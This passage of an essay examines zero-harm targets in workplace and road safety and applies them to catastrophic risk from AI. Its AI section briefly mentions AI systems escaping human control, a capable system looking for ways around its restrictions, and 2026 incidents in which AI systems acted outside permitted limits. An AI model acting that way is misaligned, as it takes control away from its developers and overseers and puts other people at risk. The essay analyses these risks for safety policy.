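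A third study, of construction, found that rewards for low injury rates did not reduce the recorded rate, but rewards for safe behaviour did. If rewards for low rates had led people to hide many injuries, the recorded rate should have fallen. There is better evidence that compulsory drug tests after an accident, which 56% of manufacturers used, lead to underreporting. A study of a large retail chain found signs that such tests discourage workers from reporting minor injuries.

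The length of the bonus period probably matters too. A yearly prize for zero injuries stops giving workers a reason to hide injuries once one has been recorded, but a monthly prize, like the one at the food warehouse, gives them that reason again at the start of each month.

Stronger evidence of gaming comes from the English health service, where managers who missed their targets could lose their jobs. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood (2006) report that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met a waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result.

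These were not zero goals, and waiting times in England did fall. But the ambulance staff who changed the figures resemble the students who overstated their word counts after narrowly missing a goal, except that the staff were professionals with careers at stake.

### Honest figures that say little

Even if every company recorded every injury, most would have too few for a useful comparison, according to Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the American name for the recorded injury rate. The researchers treat each hour of work as a trial with a tiny, constant chance of injury, so the number of injuries follows a Poisson distribution, and calculate how far the recorded rate may be from the true one.

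| Hours worked | Full-time workers for one year | 95% range if the recorded rate is 1.0 | If it is 1.5 | If it is 2.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 500 | 0.43–2.34 | 0.68–2.89 | 1.09–3.68 |
| 5 million | 2,500 | 0.68–1.48 | 1.07–2.04 | 1.52–2.64 |
| 20 million | 10,000 | 0.82–1.22 | 1.28–1.76 | 1.74–2.30 |

The ranges for injury rates of 1.0 and 2.0 stop overlapping at about 5 million hours worked, and those for 1.0 and 1.5 at about 20 million. Many companies report their rates to two decimal places, but to report a rate of 1.0 accurately to even one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours, which is what 150,000 full-time employees work in a year.

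In one of Hallowell and colleagues' examples, a company has seven injuries in 980,000 hours of work, a rate of 1.4 per 200,000 hours, and a larger company has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. A client would probably hire the larger company. But if both were equally safe, the smaller one would still have seven or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time.

Overlapping ranges are a rough test. A standard approximation gives the hours that each of two companies needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates *r*₁ and *r*₂:

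*H* ≈ 200,000 × 7.84 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

For rates of 1.4 and 0.8, *H* is about 9.6 million hours. The same formula applies to one company before and after a safety programme. If a company with 500 employees halves its true rate from 1.0 to 0.5, it needs more than nine years of figures from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. Over that time it will also have changed its managers, its equipment and perhaps its line of business.

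If a company with 100 employees records no injuries in a year, its true rate could still be as high as 3.8 by the same method, so a bonus for that year may reward only random variation.

Hallowell and colleagues also analysed 15 years of monthly figures from ten construction companies. Their best models predicted a company's rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they called the rate 96–98% random. With only a few injuries a month, chance is bound to dominate, but they found that past rates had reasonable predictive power with more than 100 months of data. Their calculation also assumes that injuries are independent, so the ranges in the table are too narrow if several workers often get hurt at once.

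Injury figures also don't reflect how serious an incident was or could have been. A cut needing four stitches and a death each count as one case, and a falling steel beam that just misses someone isn't counted.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. The refinery had linked workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

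BP set up an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, at the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents. BP paid for the panel's work, but the Safety Board's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, called the result thorough and independent (*Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*). The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries through visits, interviews, technical reviews and a workforce survey (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

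Its report relies on the distinction between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions through sound design, inspection, maintenance and alarms. A corroded pipe injures nobody until it bursts, so a refinery can neglect its pipes for years while its injury rate improves.

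According to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, BP had greatly improved its personal safety record, and before the explosion it used injury rates as its main measure of process safety. The panel concluded that this created "a false sense of confidence". It also found that equipment inspections were overdue and that audits repeatedly reported the same faults. Managers combined figures as they passed them up the company, so the head of refining could not see the results of individual refineries.

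BP had a zero goal, "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". The panel criticized BP for not translating this goal into measurable criteria for process risk or telling its managers what it expected of them. Sweden's county planners had a similar problem with Vision Zero. Used as a design principle, "no harm to people" could have led an engineer to ask what would happen if the tower overflowed, but managers judged it by injury counts, which made the refinery appear to be doing well.

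All five refineries had this zero goal, but the panel found a very positive, trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A zero goal therefore does not by itself make workers afraid to speak up. The panel also found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five, so open communication was not enough to prevent them.

BP had asked the panel not to investigate the cause of the explosion, so the panel's report cannot establish that misleading injury figures led to it. The figures were probably not the whole explanation. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that the Chemical Safety Board had concluded that BP knew about safety lapses at Texas City years before the explosion. The panel thought that executives either did not receive the warnings from individual refineries or did not act on them effectively.

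### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP. The explosion killed 11 people and led to one of the largest oil spills in history. Managers from both companies were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury.

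The danger that evening was in the well. The crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom was holding back the oil and gas, and they misread abnormal pressures as a sign that it was. The rig's seven years without a lost-time injury were a record of personal safety and did not measure whether the crew could interpret such a test.

Transocean also had a zero goal, an "incident-free workplace" at all times and everywhere. In 2011 it told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, judging by its injury figures, and paid executives safety bonuses. The executives gave the bonuses away after a public outcry. Nine of the dead worked for Transocean, but in a company with 20,000 full-time workers, nine deaths raise the recorded injury rate by only 0.045 per 200,000 hours worked (9 × 200,000 ÷ 40 million hours). Nine fewer recorded minor injuries elsewhere, such as sprained ankles,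 would offset that increase.

Texas City and Deepwater Horizon both happened under zero goals, but investigators study companies where something went wrong. A refinery with the same goal, the same bonuses and no explosion doesn't get a report of this length. If nine in ten large oil companies had a zero goal and it made no difference to safety, two independent disasters in the industry would both happen at companies with such a goal 81% of the time (0.9²). These two accidents were not independent, since BP was involved in both.

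Companies can also offer injury bonuses without a zero goal. Of the American manufacturers that rewarded low injury rates, 40% rewarded a low number of injuries and 23% rewarded a reduction; some offered more than one kind of reward. A refinery that aimed to cut injuries by 10% a year could neglect its pipes in the same way. The two cases show that a company can have good injury figures just before a disaster, but not that aiming for zero makes a disaster more likely.

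### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many companies concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom would reduce major injuries in proportion. This gave managers a reason to trust injury rates, and it implied that a zero goal covering every cut finger was also the way to prevent deaths.

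That conclusion holds only if minor and major injuries have the same causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 minor injuries a year.

| Source of minor injuries | Minor injuries a year | Deaths per minor injury | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slips, cuts and strains | 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 |
| Leaks and small fires | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |

Eliminating all slips, cuts and strains would reduce the refinery's injuries by 90% but its expected deaths by only 8%. A manager who must reduce the injury count will start with these, even though eliminating the leaks and small fires, which cause the other 10% of injuries, would reduce expected deaths by 92%.

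Heinrich wrote about accidents of the same kind, and within one kind the triangle may be a fair guide. Fatal falls from ladders, for example, probably have similar causes to those that end in bruises. But it is a mistake to expect the ratio to hold for a total that combines different hazards.

American figures fit this criticism. The rate of recorded injuries and illnesses generally fell from 1992 to 2007, but the death rate stopped falling after 2001, according to the Government Accountability Office. But new recording rules took effect in January 2002 and may explain part of the later fall in the recorded rate.

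Hallowell and colleagues found no link between injury rates and deaths at the ten construction companies they studied, and concluded that the two have different causes. But their analysis could easily have missed a moderate relationship, because deaths are rare even at large companies and injury rates over short periods are mostly random variation.

Two studies found an inverse relationship between fatal and non-fatal events. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and fatal accidents*, found that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more frequent when recorded accidents were less frequent. Barnett and Wang (2000) compared large American airlines and found that passengers' risk of death was, if anything, lower on those with more non-fatal incidents.

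Honest reporting is a more plausible explanation than minor accidents protecting people from major ones. An airline that records its small failures can correct them, while one that does not will have a cleaner record and more hidden faults. Chance could also explain the airline result, since most large carriers go years without a fatal crash and one crash can change a carrier's position completely. In Finland, the economy may have affected the two rates differently, for example by changing the kinds of building work done and workers' willingness to report injuries.

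The studies therefore give good reason to reject a fixed ratio between all minor injuries and all deaths. Minor injuries are still worth preventing for their own sake.

### Rules and measures that reduce the distortion

The simplest remedy is to stop rewarding people for low injury counts. In 2011 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, barred employers in its main recognition programme from rewarding low injury rates. GAO reports that one regional office estimated that almost 20% of the participants in its region were breaking the new rule. OSHA later softened its position on employers in general, advising in 2018 that they may offer such rewards if they also take steps to encourage reporting.

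OSHA prefers rewards that do not depend on the number of injuries, so that workers gain nothing by hiding one. Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012) lists some of OSHA's suggestions, such as T-shirts for members of safety committees, small prizes for ideas and a party when everyone has completed safety training.

Audits could also deter concealment, but employers have had little to fear from them. When GAO reviewed OSHA's system in 2009, inspectors checked the records of about 250 worksites a year out of some 130,000 in dangerous industries, an average of one audit per worksite every 520 years. Inspectors arrived about two years after the injuries and did not always interview workers, who were the only source of information independent of the employer. GAO recommended that OSHA require interviews and shorten the delay, and OSHA agreed. In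 a later round of audits, almost half of 264 worksites had errors that affected their injury rate, though most errors were minor and the sites were not a representative sample.

A company can check its own figures by comparing injuries that are easy to hide with injuries that are not. If strains and small cuts fall by 60% after it introduces a zero target but broken bones do not fall, it should suspect that workers have stopped reporting minor injuries. It could also publish an uncertainty range with its injury rate, which would discourage its board from treating a change from 1.2 to 1.0 as progress.

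The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel recommended that BP measure process safety with both lagging indicators, which count past failures such as leaks, and leading indicators, which track precautions, such as the share of safety inspections done on time. A refinery with no leaks this year may still have 50 overdue inspections, and its managers can act on those before a pipe bursts.

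*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes a similar measure for other kinds of work. Observers look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a suspended load or a deep trench, and record whether a safeguard would protect workers even if someone made a mistake. Like the Swedish rule for junctions, the measure can be applied before anyone has died. It also produces far more data than injuries do. If observers check 400 such hazards and find safeguards for 320, the company knows that about 80% are under control, give or take four percentage points.

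A manager whose bonus depended on that percentage could send the observers to the tidiest site. Bevan and Hood suggested making assessments less predictable, so that managers cannot tell exactly which figure to improve. Companies have been slow to change what they measure. Construction Executive's *Why the Total Recordable Incident Rate Doesn’t Tell the Whole Safety Story* (2025) still calls the recorded injury rate a key metric, although it warns that a rate of zero may be neither good nor real.

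## What this record implies for aiming at zero catastrophic risk from AI

A refinery with good injury figures can still explode, as the one in Texas City did. Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a harder version of this problem. Some researchers and executives fear that advanced AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon, or could escape human control, and kill millions of people or everyone. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no cases to count. Evidence from roads and workplaces therefore applies to the aim of zero catastrophic risk from AI only by analogy.

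### How much risk people would accept

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, put the risk of extinction that humanity would accept at "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" in testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He reasoned in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be 10 to 100 times smaller.

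Russell's limit of a 1 in 100 million risk of extinction per year is less extreme than it sounds when measured in average deaths per year. With 8 billion people alive, it equals 80 deaths a year, fewer than the 203 people who died on Swedish roads in 2025. A yearly risk of 0.1% equals 8 million deaths a year. These averages leave out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

Leading figures in AI think the actual risk is far higher. According to the same interview, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity at 25%, Elon Musk at 20%, and Google's Sundar Pichai at 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports similar odds from researchers, some much higher. These are personal judgements without a stated period, while Russell's limit is annual. He thinks AI systems are 100,000 to a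 million times too dangerous, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.1–1%, or roughly a 10% chance spread over 10 to 100 years.

Other demands come closer to a target of zero risk. In a statement published by the US senator Chuck Schumer, Russell wrote that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. In October 2025, he and about 800 others signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a ban resembles a zero target because superintelligence can't cause a catastrophe if nobody builds it.

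*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is named after *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on American carmakers. (AUC measures how well a system tells two categories apart.) The paper argues that a system that causes harm is unsafe however well it performs. But it is about the harm AI already does, especially to marginalised people. Its standard, if applied literally to roads, would be stricter than Sweden's, which tolerates crashes that cause only dents and bruises.

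At the other extreme, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies. Someone who accepts this has little reason to want a special goal for AI catastrophes.

### What developers promise

The leading developers have not adopted a target of zero or a number like Russell's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but does not define that phrase as a probability.

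According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's old policy listed the safety measures needed to keep risk at an acceptable level and committed it to pausing development without them. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model for safety reasons only when it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk and its own precautions fall short of theirs. It must also explain in regular reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. That is much closer to cost-benefit analysis than to Tingvall and Haworth's rule that life can never be exchanged for other benefits.

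Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) expresses risk in words. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions, as "low". It rates severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice as "very unlikely", and Anthropic's precautions as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed.

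Readers can interpret these words very differently. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of misalignment that the precautions would not contain is 0.4% (1% × 40%). If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.004%. These figures differ by a factor of 100, and both are far above Russell's limit. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything so harmful. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that METR, which tests AI systems, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low.

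OpenAI favours safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured arguments that a system is "acceptably safe" to use in a given setting. The method therefore allows for some risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain major training runs. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. This is a distant goal of the kind Edvardsson and Hansson defend, but it concerns the quality of an argument rather than the number of people harmed.

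Both companies have since gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then proposed industry-wide limits on what AI systems can do, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before exceeding a limit, a company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. They did not specify who would enforce this. Amodei called for a law allowing regulators to block the training or release of models whose risks they consider unacceptable, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Russell's number is one possible definition of "unacceptable" risk, which still has to be defined.

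### Borrowing from other industries

Writers on AI seem to have made little use of Vision Zero. An exception, *Vision Zero: on a Provable Method for Eliminating Roadway Accidents* (2019), concerns driver-assistance systems that keep cars out of dangerous situations, not catastrophic risk from AI. The paper also wrongly gives the Swedish goal a deadline of 2020.

Writers on AI safety who look to other industries mostly draw on the study of accidents. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes seven lessons from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies how the design and management of a whole system can lead to accidents. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also uses her work to criticise technical research on AI safety.

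*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies lessons from three disasters to AI companies: the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, managers became more confident that the damage was acceptable. Eventually, engineers who wanted to postpone a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, although managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

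Barkett and colleagues think AI companies could make the same mistake, because each model released without a disaster makes the next one easier to approve. They recommend that companies produce new safety evidence for every generation of models, and that the people who can stop a release not report to those under pressure to release the model.

Barkett and colleagues chose the three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Like Texas City and Deepwater Horizon, these cases can show how an organisation drifts into disaster but not how often this happens. The researchers also acknowledge that AI companies pay more attention to this danger than NASA or Boeing did. They do not consider whether zero is the right goal, so the comparisons below with Vision Zero and zero harm are inferences.

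### A goal without a death count

Sweden's road authorities can count deaths every year, set a limit for 2030 and check whether they are on course. There have been no AI catastrophes to count, and there probably would have been none even if the risk had been considerable. At a risk of 5% a year, the chance of four years passing without a catastrophe is 81% (0.95⁴).

A building company's ten years without a death are almost no evidence of its safety, and the problem is far worse for AI catastrophes. Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is below Russell's limit would take about 300 million years. Even that record would be misleading for extinction, because anyone alive to examine it would find no extinctions, however high the risk had been.

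Road engineers also get many chances to learn. If Sweden's first median barrier had killed drivers, as its opponents predicted, the authority could have taken it down. Barkett and colleagues warn that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to recover or work out what had gone wrong. People could survive some catastrophes and learn from them, but relying on that means accepting the first catastrophe.

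Zero is more useful to AI developers as a design principle than as a count, because the principle does not depend on past deaths. Swedish planners assume that drivers will make mistakes. An AI company can likewise assume that a model will misbehave, and ask what would stop this from becoming a catastrophe. OpenAI similarly uses several layers of protection in case one fails.

Even so, road engineers have two advantages over AI developers. They can design roads to keep crash forces within what a human body can survive, while AI developers have no comparable standard. A capable AI system might also look for ways around its restrictions, a problem that cars do not pose.

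The Swedish rule on responsibility can also be applied to AI. If developers are the system designers, they must prevent a catastrophe even when a user breaks the rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon. Russell's demand for proof is similar. In Sweden, however, the principle hardly became law. Like the Swedish bodies that resisted it, AI companies are few, organised and able to influence the rules that would bind them.

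### What could replace an interim target

Without deaths to count, developers could set dated goals for their precautions. Anthropic's policy requires a public list of such goals, which should be "ambitious, yet achievable", much like the challenging but achievable targets that Elvik recommended for road safety. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), set in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027, was to improve how the company tests its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Its own testing was to become at least as good at finding weaknesses as the outsiders it pays to report them. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026.

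Anyone can check whether such a goal has a date and what it requires, so it does well on precision. But Anthropic itself chose the goal and judged the result. A company can also meet a goal like this without reducing the risk of catastrophe, like the police in Edvardsson Björnberg's example. An outside body could choose some of the goals and test whether the company had met them.

Near misses are another possible substitute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat them as early warnings, and recommends that auditors of AI companies do the same. But Heinrich's triangle is a reason for caution. A company could halve its minor incidents, such as chatbots giving rude answers, without making a catastrophe less likely. The useful near misses are those that could have become catastrophes if one more precaution had failed.

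AI companies might hide incidents as employers hide injuries, because either can drive away customers or bring in regulators. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI companies disclose too little for outsiders to verify their safety claims. An AI incident that harms nobody also leaves no medical claim to check against the company's records. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their systems acted outside permitted limits and affected other organisations, but incidents that stay inside a company are easier to conceal.

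*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for simple ways to report near misses and protection for people who raise concerns. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting like that used in American aviation. A target of zero incidents would work against these proposals, because the number of reports may need to rise at first.

Auditors could plant harmless test incidents to estimate how many real ones a company misses. Suppose they plant 100 and the company's monitoring catches 80. If the company records 40 real incidents that year, the true number is probably about 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). The estimate would be too low if real incidents were harder to notice than planted ones, or if managers removed some real incidents from the record after the monitoring caught them.

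### A fixed limit or a falling risk

A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over 50 years. A risk that starts at 1% but halves every year never reaches 2% in total, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2.

| Years | Constant risk of 0.1% | 1% at first, halving every year | 1% at first, falling by 10% a year |
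|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

(The figures for the halving risk round up to 2.0% but stay just below it.)

This is probably the best argument for aiming at zero rather than at a fixed level. If a regulator considers 0.1% a year acceptable, it can stop once developers reach that level, even though the total risk keeps growing for as long as people use the technology. Aiming at zero gives the regulator a reason to keep pushing the yearly risk down.

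The argument has limits. The halving risk is the more dangerous one for the first 20 years. A risk that falls too slowly is little better than a constant one. If it falls by 10% a year, a pace few countries have matched with road deaths, it takes about a century to become the safer choice. An annual risk can also approach zero while the cumulative risk keeps growing towards certainty. If the annual risk is 1% in the first year, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the cumulative risk reaches about 4.4% after 50 years.

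A fixed limit can also be low enough that the accumulated risk hardly matters. At Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year, the total would take about two million years to reach 2%. The argument is therefore stronger against lenient fixed limits than against fixed limits in general. A regulator could also combine the two approaches, as Sweden does, by setting a limit for each year and lowering it over time. A limit that began at 0.1% and halved every year would keep the total below 0.2%.

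All these figures assume that someone can measure the yearly risk and reduce it at will. Nobody can measure a 0.1% risk of catastrophe from AI, and the risk may rise as systems become more capable. Developers would then need better precautions every year just to keep the risk from rising. Adopting a zero vision did not make American roads safer, and it does not make the risk from AI halve.

### How a demand for zero can go wrong

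A strict demand for zero risk can keep a more dangerous system in use. Suppose an existing AI model has a 3 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, and its replacement has a 1 in 100,000 chance. A regulator who requires proof of zero risk from every new model must reject the replacement, so people keep using the old model. The regulator could avoid this by also withdrawing the old model, provided its users did not switch to something worse.

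AI might also reduce other dangers. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophic pandemic is 10 in a million, and an AI system that detects outbreaks would halve it but add a risk of 1 in a million. The total would fall from 10 in a million to 6. Insisting on zero risk from AI would rule out the system and leave the total at 10. The government that put road deaths first made the same mistake, and saved eleven lives instead of twenty.

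In a related argument, Anthropic writes that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose the careful company contributes 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophe, and three others contribute 0.3 points each. If it stops and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls from 1.0% to 0.9%. If its absence raises their combined risk by more than 0.1 points, the total rises above 1.0%. Whether that would happen is an empirical question, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen. The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. A road authority cannot make this argument for delaying safety work, because it has no competitors that could overtake it while it rebuilds a junction.

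Strict rules can also divert effort from safety. Anthropic originally required a full assessment of its models every three months. It extended the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee who led the 2026 rewrite welcomed the end of some requirements that he felt were "distorting our safety efforts".

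The opposite danger is a company announcing a strict goal and dropping it when it becomes hard to keep, as American cities did when they promised zero deaths and then cancelled road projects. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat "when inconvenient" and has now largely given up hard commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and it explained the change publicly. But a promise to pause gives little protection when it is most needed if it lasts only until competitors make pausing a disadvantage.

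Companies can also act on safety without a zero goal. OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next models from November to January. Both decisions were voluntary, and OpenAI complained that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied similar standards. A legal requirement would reduce that disadvantage, at least among companies in the same country.

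To tell whether a company's safety policy is improving or eroding, Barkett and colleagues suggest recording every revision and checking whether it followed new evidence about safety or a competitor's move. Anthropic's February 2026 revision looks more like a response to competitors, since the company explained it by what other developers might do. One revision isn't enough to show a trend, but Anthropic had issued four more versions by July, which researchers could examine in the same way.
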